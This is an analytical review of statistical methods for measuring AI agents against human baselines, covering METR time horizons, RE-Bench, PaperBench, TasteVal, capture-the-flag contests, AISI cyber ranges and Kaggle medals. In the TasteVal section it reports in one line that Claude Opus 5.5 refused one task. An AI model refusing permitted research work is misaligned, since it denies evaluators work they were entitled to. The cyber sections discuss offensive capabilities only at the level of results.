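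Barry demonstrated this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This imaginary model was at least as good as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

Until March 2026, a fault in METR's software had a similar effect. The software penalised steep slopes, a standard technique called *regularisation*, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

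Barry then tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One gave all models the same slope, and another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on even the easiest tasks. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or error measures that penalized surprising failures less. A few assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape. The simplest of these averaged the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

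For Opus 4.6, the methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of the alternative methods gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many gave longer 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The differences were generally smaller for other models, whose horizons are further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

To see which method predicts best, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and tested its predictions on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope had the lowest error on both measures. Separate slopes apparently add more noise than they remove. With the common slope, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours. This is a large change from 12 hours, but it is small compared with the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Barry likewise concludes that the choice of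 tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

A gap in one range of lengths can also distort the fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in METR's original study, even though, as shash42 points out, it passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It passed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. With a slope of 0.6, the curve would predict a success rate of about 42% on the one-to-two-hour tasks. The observed rate had a margin of about 15 points either way, so the discrepancy is only slightly larger than the noise expected from a small group of tasks.

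### Differences between tasks of the same length

The time a task takes humans predicts an agent's success only on average. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if task length alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent, an agent's runs on a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time, compared with 83% in METR's data.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) gives two definitions of an 80% horizon. The *typical* 80% horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for its length. The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

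Suppose three tasks each take people an hour, and an agent's chances of success on them are 98%, 80% and 20%. Its chance on the middle task is 80%, but its average is only 66%. Because success can't exceed 100%, the easy task raises the average much less than the hard one lowers it. The marginal 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the typical one. At 50%, chances can rise as far as they can fall, so the two definitions agree.

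Moss argues that METR reports roughly the typical version and that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The distinction is useful because a company that gives an agent varied work needs to know the marginal rate. But the size of the claimed error is doubtful. METR fits its curve to results from all the tasks together, with no term for a task's difficulty beyond its length. Such a fit estimates the average success rate, which is the marginal version, though the estimate can be wrong if the curve has the wrong shape.

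Barry's comparison provides a check on Moss's correction. One of its methods averages success over tasks of similar length, which measures the marginal success rate directly, without assuming a logistic curve. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizons from this and the other methods differed by at most a factor of about two. Most of the alternatives gave longer 80% horizons than METR's curve, whereas Moss's correction shortens them.

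### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by 26 AI systems, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. On their curve, difficulty can rise or stay level as tasks get longer, but it can't fall.

In METR's suite, difficulty for AI systems rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

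The flat stretch makes horizons within it very uncertain. If difficulty rises a quarter as fast there as usual, an error in estimated ability that would shift a system's horizon by one doubling elsewhere will shift it by four. METR's intervals don't account for this, because each bootstrap round uses the same straight-line assumption. For systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

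Their two models both beat the common-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures of accuracy when tested on task families left out of the fit. Much of the gain came from the six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch has little effect on the latest horizons. One of the models also allows for correlation between runs on the same task, which reduces the influence of tasks with many runs.

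Their models also estimate each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart may track ability well even where its conversion into human time is wrong.

Nobody knows whether the conversion stays roughly straight for tasks longer than those in the 228-task suite. Nguyen and Fithian note that new, longer tasks could produce another flat stretch, or a steep one, and that the usual checks on a logistic fit would not detect either. A flat stretch beyond 30 hours would make horizons jump even if the systems improved little.

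### Levels and trends

The evidence for a trend, such as "horizons double every four or five months", is much better than the evidence for a level, such as "this model has a 12-hour horizon". Horizons have grown so much that even a large error in one of them changes the estimated growth rate only moderately.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the 228-task suite, and Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 6.5 times, or once every 151 days. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. A true value of 170 minutes would give a doubling time of 176 days, and 729 minutes would give 128 days. Across the interval, the horizon varies by a factor of 4.3, but the doubling time varies by a factor of only 1.4.

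METR fits its trend to every model that was the best available at its release, so the trend depends less on any single model. Errors in human times that affect every horizon equally also cancel out in the trend.

The main objection is that METR's own revision of the suite changed the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
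| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because METR changed its tasks, not because AI had suddenly sped up. The change raised the implied yearly growth in time horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Some readers took this as evidence that AI was progressing faster. *METR Time Horizons* called the faster progress the most relevant part of the update for people who follow AI, and linked the current growth rate, which it put at about tenfold a year, to a median forecast of three years until artificial general intelligence.

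METR replies that 131 days is within the old interval of 129 to 211, but concedes that this is weak reassurance. The old interval describes what might happen with a new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily, so chance alone should have moved the estimate less than that interval suggests. METR thinks the likely explanation is the slight change in the mix of task difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it considers the new suite better overall. The unchanged figure for 2019 onwards doesn't settle the question, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and reused their old horizons.

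Much of the change seems to come from older models. On the 170-task suite, the early GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes. This gives a doubling time of 172 days between them, compared with 151 days on the new suite. About four fifths of that difference comes from the new suite's lower estimate for GPT-4. Both of GPT-4's estimates fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where small changes in results or tasks can change a horizon greatly. Starting the trend from a model with a horizon above 30 minutes would avoid this problem but cover a much shorter period.

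The data therefore support a doubling time of roughly four to six months since 2023 for horizons on METR's software tasks. The 131-day estimate can't be read as a correction of the 165-day estimate, because the two suites don't measure exactly the same thing.

It is harder to establish whether growth is speeding up. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Moss argues that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories. Doubling times are shorter for later periods, but those periods cover less time, so the estimates use fewer models and depend more on the horizons at either end.

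Forecasts depend heavily on which period's doubling time is used. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, one more year of growth would give a horizon of about 19 hours using the doubling time for 2019 onwards, 37 hours for 2023 onwards, and 93 hours for 2024 onwards.

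## Comparing scores on machine learning research tasks under a fixed time budget

A time horizon needs tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Much machine learning research has no natural pass mark, because a researcher who makes a program faster can usually make it faster still. An evaluator can set one, but then an agent that barely reaches it counts the same as one that far exceeds it. METR (2026) notes in its proposal for a dollar-based metric that keeping the full score lets a study detect differences between models with fewer runs. But the result then depends on how the evaluator scales the scores, what budgets the agent and the human get, and which human attempt the agent has to beat.

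### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024. In each of its seven environments, the person or agent receives a working but mediocre solution and tries to improve its score. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per environment.

The raw scores come in different units, such as seconds or prediction error, so METR rescaled them:

**scaled score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)**

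The starting solution gets 0, and a strong reference solution written in advance gets 1. If the starting program takes 10 milliseconds and the reference takes 2, a program that takes 4 gets 0.75. A solution that beats the reference gets more than 1.

The choice of scale can determine who scores higher. Suppose a person reduces the time to 4 milliseconds in two such environments, while an agent reduces it to 1 millisecond in the first and makes no progress in the second. The person averages 0.75 and the agent 0.56. If the evaluator takes logarithms of the times before scaling them, so that each halving counts equally, the agent averages 0.72 and the person 0.57.

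In the 2024 results, whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time budget. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the human score was the best of four eight-hour attempts, and no expert worked on an environment for 32 hours.

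The two-hour comparison probably favors the agents slightly. All the experts were making eight-hour attempts, so their two-hour scores measure their progress a quarter of the way through. Someone with only two hours would have skipped the slow preparation. For this reason, METR (2026) recommends in a survey of capability metrics that both people and agents be told their budget and scoring rule, although it says the size of the effect is unclear.

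Gaps between AI set-ups can shrink with time in the same way. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their memory from earlier tasks with agents that started each task without it, usually with 30 minutes per task. The agents with memory led by 24 points a quarter of the way through and by 1.2 points at the deadline. Measuring scores at only one of these times would not have shown that the gap shrank.

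The Shape of Code's *Comparing developer/LLM coding performance* (2025) criticises RE-Bench for using tasks so complicated that most people had time for only one. With about ten people per environment, the 95% confidence interval for their average score is about ±0.7 standard deviations of individual scores. Any general claim is much less certain because there are only seven environments, and more attempts would not change that, as the earlier seven-task calculation showed. A bootstrap that resamples only the attempts omits this uncertainty.

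The 2024 scores are also long out of date. METR's time-horizon suite uses five of the environments as pass-or-fail tasks, with pass marks based on human results. Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all its runs on at least four of them. Success rates that high are a poor measure of how far ahead of people the newest models are.

### What counts as an equal budget

An equal budget can mean equal wall-clock time, equal compute or equal spending. RE-Bench reported results by all three, although its spending figures left out the cost of running experiments. Equal wall-clock time favours agents on tasks that mostly involve writing code, because agents usually work much faster than people. The advantage is smaller when both spend most of their time waiting for a model to train.

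A second benchmark shows that the choice of time budget can reverse a result. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch and scores them on the weighted share of requirements they meet. For four of the papers, the study also tracked human participants' scores over time. OpenAI's o1 model led early on, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. People started more slowly and overtook it after 24 hours.

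After 36 hours each, people were therefore ahead of o1, but o1 was ahead at equal spending. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 in API fees, so 36 hours would cost about $1,200. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, that pays for eight hours of a person's work, and after eight hours people were still behind.

This calculation leaves out GPU rental and treats every recorded human hour as paid work, although some of those hours passed while experiments ran unattended. If half of the recorded hours were unattended and unpaid, $1,200 would buy 16 recorded hours, still fewer than the 24 that people needed to overtake o1.

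Comparing costs also requires estimating what human progress costs, which can be hard. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. With up to $10,000 for computing and API fees, Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the training time by about 1.5%. METR estimated that each 1% reduction takes about $2,500 of human labour, so people could achieve about 4% for $10,000. If the true cost were $10,000 per 1%, people would achieve only 1% for the same money, less than the agent did.

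The $2,500 figure is based partly on interviews with two contributors about six of their improvements. The effort per 1% ranged from about 4 to 53 hours. When METR varied the cost from $1,000 to $10,000 per 1%, the spending level at which people overtake Opus 4.8 moved from $120 to $14,400.

A fixed time budget can also be used for one long run or split into several short ones. Suppose an agent's half-hour runs have an average score of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Sixteen of them fit into eight hours, and the best of the sixteen will average about 0.65. One eight-hour run might do worse if the agent tends to get stuck. Taking the best of several short runs suits agents much better than people, who may need half an hour just to understand the problem. It also requires a reliable way to pick the best run, which RE-Bench provides in most environments by letting agents check their own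 scores.

### The best-attempt effect

Some studies compare an agent with the best human attempt at each task instead of the average attempt. This standard is higher, but it depends on how many people the evaluator recruits.

Suppose two equally skilled people attempt a task, and individual scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2σ and an average size of 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The better score is above the midpoint of the two by half their difference, so on average it is about 0.56σ above the mean. The expected best score rises as more people attempt the task.

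| People attempting the task | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that one more equally good attempt beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9% |

The last column is 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best. An agent as good as the people would therefore lose to the best of ten on 91% of tasks. If the evaluator recruited only two people per task, the same agent would lose on 67%.

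A high standard is reasonable because some people are badly matched to a task or lose interest, and because an evaluator may want to know whether AI can beat a strong expert instead of a typical one. But the standard should not depend on the recruitment budget. With ten attempts at a task, an evaluator can take the best score in every group of three and average the 120 results. This estimates the expected best score of three people, so it is comparable with a study that recruited only three.

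An agent's best run can also score far above its average. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, reports an average score of about 31 on one task, where the best of three runs scored 80. Comparing the best of three runs with the best of three people treats both sides alike. Comparing an agent's average with the best person favors the person, and comparing its best run with the average person favors the agent.

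Selecting the best result causes a further error when scores are noisy. On the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. Even if none were better than the original, the best measured result would be expected to look about 3.1 standard deviations better by chance. METR therefore reran each of the agents' claimed improvements at least 40 times, and the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Rerunning removes this error, but not the advantage of picking the best of several real attempts.

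### PaperBench's human baseline

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks. One of these four attempts ended after 24 hours of work. On the other three papers, the selected attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

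If the study had picked the best of three final scores, the selected scores would on average have been 0.85 standard deviations above a typical participant's. Selection would then explain the entire 14.8-point lead over o1 if final scores on the same paper had a standard deviation of about 17 points. The study actually selected on scores after one week, which probably makes the effect smaller. If those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, the expected advantage would be 0.6 standard deviations, and the standard deviation would have to be about 25 points to explain the entire lead. Nobody can check this directly, because the people who stopped after a week have no final score.

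Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which probably raised their scores, so the baseline does not measure unaided human skill. The result is still reasonable evidence that a well-matched expert with AI tools could outperform o1 on these three papers, given enough time.

Starace and colleagues defend the benchmark's small number of papers by pointing out that it checks 8,316 requirements. But results on requirements from the same paper are correlated. One bug, for example, can make many of them fail. If the correlation were only 0.1, each paper would count for at most ten independent requirements, however many it had, and the three papers in the human comparison would count for at most 30.

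### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is meant to measure skill at designing experiments separately from skill at programming. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. A person or AI model describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of wall-clock time.

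Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The human baseline for each task is the best expert attempt. Each of the 20 AI models made six runs per task, and its result is the average of those runs.

The *performance multiplier* compares final scores on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. The *compute multiplier* compares how much GPU time the model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the model reaches the best expert's final score after 20 of its 40 hours, its compute multiplier is 2.

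| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |

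Opus 5.5 needed less than half the GPU time but finished only 14% higher. Both can be true because even a small gain takes many hours late in an attempt. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) with no clear acceleration. The compute multiplier is the right measure for forecasting how far AI can stretch a fixed supply of GPUs, but its growth doesn't mean that the quality of the models' results is doubling every three months.

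The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples tasks and then runs within each task. Most of the width comes from differences between tasks, whose compute multipliers often vary by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its result covers only seven, and a bootstrap over so few tasks probably gives too narrow an interval. Widening the interval to match a t-interval for seven tasks gives roughly 0.9 to 5.7, so the model's lead over the best experts is likely but not certain.

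Its lead over a typical expert is clearer, because the 24 attempts average three per task, which puts the human standard about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert. Jaffe and Sherburn also describe using, at each score, the expert who reached it with the least GPU time. This can raise the standard further by combining one person's fast start with another's strong finish. The bootstrap keeps these human results fixed, so its intervals don't measure how the standard would change with more experts.

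Suppose one standard deviation between experts corresponds to a factor of two in GPU time. Opus 5.5's multiplier against an average expert would then be about 4, with a widened interval of roughly 1.7 to 10. Opus 4.8, which appears slightly worse than the experts in the table, would have a multiplier of about 1.5. The factor of two is an assumption, but the direction of the correction is clear. Reporting every expert's result would let readers calculate the correction properly.

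Opus 5.5 and the experts had equal GPU time, but an average expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary, about 32 times as much as the $282 for an average Opus 5.5 run. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the best expert at lower cost on all four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending.

A shorter budget also did not change the ranking much. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every attempt off earlier, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for all budgets from 10 to 40 GPU hours. In RE-Bench in 2024, by contrast, people overtook agents within eight hours. The tasks differ, however, and TasteVal's experts did not do their own programming.

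The experts may have been at some disadvantage because they had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automated monitor rejected about six of their proposed experiments per attempt, mostly for leaving out necessary details, compared with fewer than one for Opus 5.5. The rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts gained experience, so this probably explains little of the gap.

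The tasks also suit AI because they provide a quick, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, and its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall was not statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this harder version, so the 0.54 compares a model without the scoring method to experts who had it.

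Studies like this will need a different measure as agents improve, because the spending level at which people overtake an agent has no finite value if they never do. METR points out that a ratio of costs at a fixed score still works in that case, but only for a score that people have reached. TasteVal has already met this limit. Once a model passes the best expert's final score, a direct comparison shows only how quickly the model reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human terms, using models that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The 2.30 for Opus 5.5 depends on that conversion as well as on the 24 experts.

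## Using competitions and public records as human baselines

An average expert attempt in TasteVal cost more than $9,000. Competitions supply human results almost free, because hundreds or thousands of people enter for prizes, practice or fun, and the organisers publish the scores. However, the evaluator can't control which tasks the organisers set or who enters, and usually nobody records how long each entrant worked.

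### Capture-the-flag contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness in a file, program or server. Teams earn points by submitting flags. Scoring is automatic, which makes these contests convenient for testing AI agents.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests from March 2025 that AI agents could enter alongside people. Hack The Box, a security training company, provided the challenges.

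| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
| Registered teams | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
| Challenges solved by the best agent | 19 | 20 |
| Best agent's rank | 20 | 859 |

The best agent in Cyber Apocalypse finished in about the top 10% of registered teams, but only in the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge. Just over half of the registered teams solved nothing. Some of them may have worked for five days and failed, while others may never have opened a challenge. Unless evaluators know how many teams were in each group, they can't calculate what share of the teams that tried did worse than the agent.

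The entrants competed in teams, which averaged 2.3 players in Cyber Apocalypse. A team can work on several challenges at once, so its total may be higher than any member could reach alone.

With thousands of teams, chance differences between people hardly affect the human average, but the choice of challenges still affects it. An agent called CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges in one contest (95% Wilson interval 76% to 99%) and 20 of 62 in the other (22% to 45%). The intervals don't overlap, so either contest alone would have given a misleading idea of how well CAI does on contest challenges in general.

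The challenges differed in kind as well as difficulty. AI vs. Humans used only cryptography and reverse-engineering problems that entrants could solve on their own computers, and the organisers aimed for a difficulty at which an earlier agent would solve about half. About two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required contact with other machines. Petrov and Volkov had not designed their own Claude Code agent for such contact, and it solved 19 of 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans but 5 of 62 in Cyber Apocalypse.

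Programming contests can have even fewer tasks. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). This is strong evidence about those five problems, but it leaves the system's success rate on similar problems uncertain, because a system that failed 45% of them would still solve five out of five about one time in 20.

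### Who counts as a human team

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* counts the teams that attempted at least one challenge: 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. But across all these teams, the reported solve rate for AI teams was 3.2 times that of human-only teams.

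Inactive or inexperienced human teams explain part of that ratio. Only 46% of the human teams solved anything, compared with 73% of the AI teams. When Hack The Box compared only the top 5% of each group, the ratio fell to 1.69.

The averaging method also matters. Hack The Box calculated the ratio of AI to human solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives hard challenges a lot of influence. Suppose 50% of human teams and 60% of AI teams solve an easy challenge, while 2% and 10% solve a hard one. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, for an average of 3.1. But the AI teams' average solve rate is 35%, only 1.35 times the human teams' 26%.

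The AI teams did not all work in the same way either. Hack The Box says they had humans in the loop. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that finished fifth with an operator who solved nothing by hand but restarted it and encouraged it when it gave up. Other operators may have helped more.

It is also becoming harder to tell which competition results are human. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Half of all solves came within 13.8 hours of the start, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. AI could be one reason, but the challenges, the entrants and their preparation also changed. A 2026 leaderboard is therefore a poor baseline for unaided people unless the organisers run a separate track for them and enforce its rules.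 Older leaderboards are more clearly human, but models may have been trained on published solutions to those challenges.

Evaluators can also give agents an advantage by entering many of them and judging by the best result. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared 12 combinations of model and agent software with a contest's top ten human teams. The best of the 12 scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second, at a cost of $95. The same agent software scored 1,100 points with an older model.

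### First-solve times

Contests also supply human times. The benchmark Cybench (2024) takes 40 tasks from past contests and rates each by its *first-solve time*, the time the fastest team needed. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, lists times from 2 minutes to 25 hours. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) notes that AI companies widely adopted Cybench, but it is now too easy to separate the strongest models well. Scores on Cybench and similar leaderboards are often above 80%, according to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026).

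A first-solve time is the minimum of many times, so it falls as more teams enter. Let S(t) be the probability that one team is still working at time t. If N teams start together and work independently, the probability that none has finished is S(t)^N. The typical first-solve time is the value of t at which

**S(t)^N = 0.5**

With 100 teams, S(t) is 0.5^(1/100), or 99.3%, so the typical first solve comes when only 0.7% of teams would be expected to have finished. If times are lognormal, that is 2.46 standard deviations below the mean log time.

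Suppose the median team needs four hours and the standard deviation of the log times, σ, is 0.78. METR estimated this σ for its own baseliners, and it is plausible for security contests too. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation of solve times for five challenges, which imply a σ from about 0.5 to 1.0.

| Teams working on the challenge | Typical first-solve time | Median time divided by first-solve time |
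|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 75 minutes | 3 |
| 100 | 35 minutes | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 12 |
| 8,000 | 13 minutes | 19 |

The challenge is equally hard in every row. Recruiting more people normally improves the estimate of a typical time, but here it moves the figure further from that time. The bottom rows depend heavily on the assumption that times are lognormal, which is doubtful so far from the middle of the distribution. Even the best team needs a few minutes to read the instructions.

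An evaluator can't correct all first-solve times by the same factor, because contests differ in size. Under these assumptions, a 20-minute first solve implies a median of about 2.3 hours if 100 teams were working on the challenge and 4 hours if 1,000 were. The correction depends on how many teams seriously tried that challenge, which organisers seldom publish.

Peters used first-solve times as the human baseline for Cybench and to anchor estimates for other contest tasks. He found that the best models in mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes. When a commenter objected that first-solve times are the fastest in a group, Peters agreed that this could be a large part of why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's. If all the human times should have been seven times longer, the corrected horizon would be 42 minutes.

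Petrov and Volkov used a more typical time and got a longer horizon. Hack The Box records when a participant first opens a challenge's files or starts its server, and when they submit the flag. From the median time between the two, they estimated a horizon of about an hour for the agents in Cyber Apocalypse. Changing the share of top teams that counted as experts changed the estimate, but not its order of magnitude.

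The median also has two sources of error. It includes time when people sleep or work on another challenge, which makes it too long. It leaves out teams that never submit the flag, which makes it too short on hard challenges. If organisers published when every team opened each challenge, including teams that failed, evaluators could reduce the second error by treating the failures as censored attempts.

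### Timing security professionals directly

By 2026, researchers had begun to replace contest times with times from recruited professionals. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professionals on a study of 291 tasks. The best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

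Some of the human times are still estimates. *Think Fast* (2026) reports measured times for 36 of the 127 tasks in one part of the task set, which consists of short exercises in writing security-related commands.

A sample of only ten people could also be faster or slower than professionals in general, which would shift the whole time scale. Suppose stable differences in speed between professionals have a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural-log units, and all ten people contribute equally. Their average then has a standard error of 0.5/√10, or 0.16, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of 1.36 in each direction. This alone would put the three-hour horizon between about 2.2 and 4.1 hours, and adding tasks would not narrow the range. The agent's token limit had a larger effect. Raising it for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens (units of text that the model processes) increased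 the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, also recruited ten professionals, but had them test a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Their ARTEMIS agent ranked above nine of the ten. If the ten resemble a random sample of professionals, the Wilson interval for the share the agent would beat on this network is 60% to 98%. This interval does not account for variation between the agent's own runs.

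The participants found 49 different vulnerabilities in total, and each person found between 3 and 13. Lin and colleagues report that most of the vulnerabilities were found by only one or two people, and that the time participants spent actively working did not correlate with their success. Findings per hour would therefore be a poor measure of skill. Because the study used only one network, it can't estimate how much the human–AI gap varies between networks, however many professionals it recruits.

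Recruiting less specialised people creates a different problem. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes work in which novices and technical users, given eight hours and an August 2025 chatbot, still found the harder contest challenges very difficult. In a baseline of completion times from such people, most attempts would be censored.

### AISI's tasks and simulated networks

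The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates time horizons from a suite of short, separate tasks, one of its two kinds of cyber test. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human baselines for them. GPT-5.5 passed five of the six every time, even with a tight token limit, so the suite can no longer show where such models start to fail.

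The other kind is a *cyber range*, a simulated company network that an agent has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours, though this isn't a measured completion time. If the estimate is as noisy as METR researchers' estimates of task length, the true figure could be from under 3 hours to over 150.

In AISI's tests, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on The Last Ones is 31% to 83%. More runs would narrow that interval but add little evidence about its success on other networks. Its average success rate across the two ranges is 45%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. For a sample of two, the t-multiplier is 12.7, so the 95% interval is ±190 points, which covers every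 possible success rate. AISI does not calculate time horizons from its ranges because it has only two.

In December 2026, AISI reported results on a harder network, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). These results are clear evidence of a large difference between models on that network.

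Even on Zero Energy, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and repeating the runs could not correct this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Evaluators would need timed attempts by people on the same network to compare this with a skilled human.

### Kaggle medals

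Kaggle is a website where teams compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a given problem. MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. It scores an agent's submission, finds where that score would have ranked on the original leaderboard, and reports how often the agent would have won a medal.

In the 2024 results, the best agent used OpenAI's o1-preview model and earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions. With one run on each of 75 independent competitions, the confidence interval would be roughly 10% to 27%. The result is too old to show what current agents can do, but human-based pass marks are still in use. METR mentions the 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview as examples.

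Kaggle awards medals by rank, with cutoffs that depend on how many teams enter. Bronze goes to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 teams in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in larger ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the bronze cutoff is 0.25 standard deviations above the average entrant in a small competition and 1.28 in a large one. An agent 0.75 standard deviations above average would win bronze in every small competition but no large one. An agent's medal rate could therefore rise just because the mix of competitions changed.

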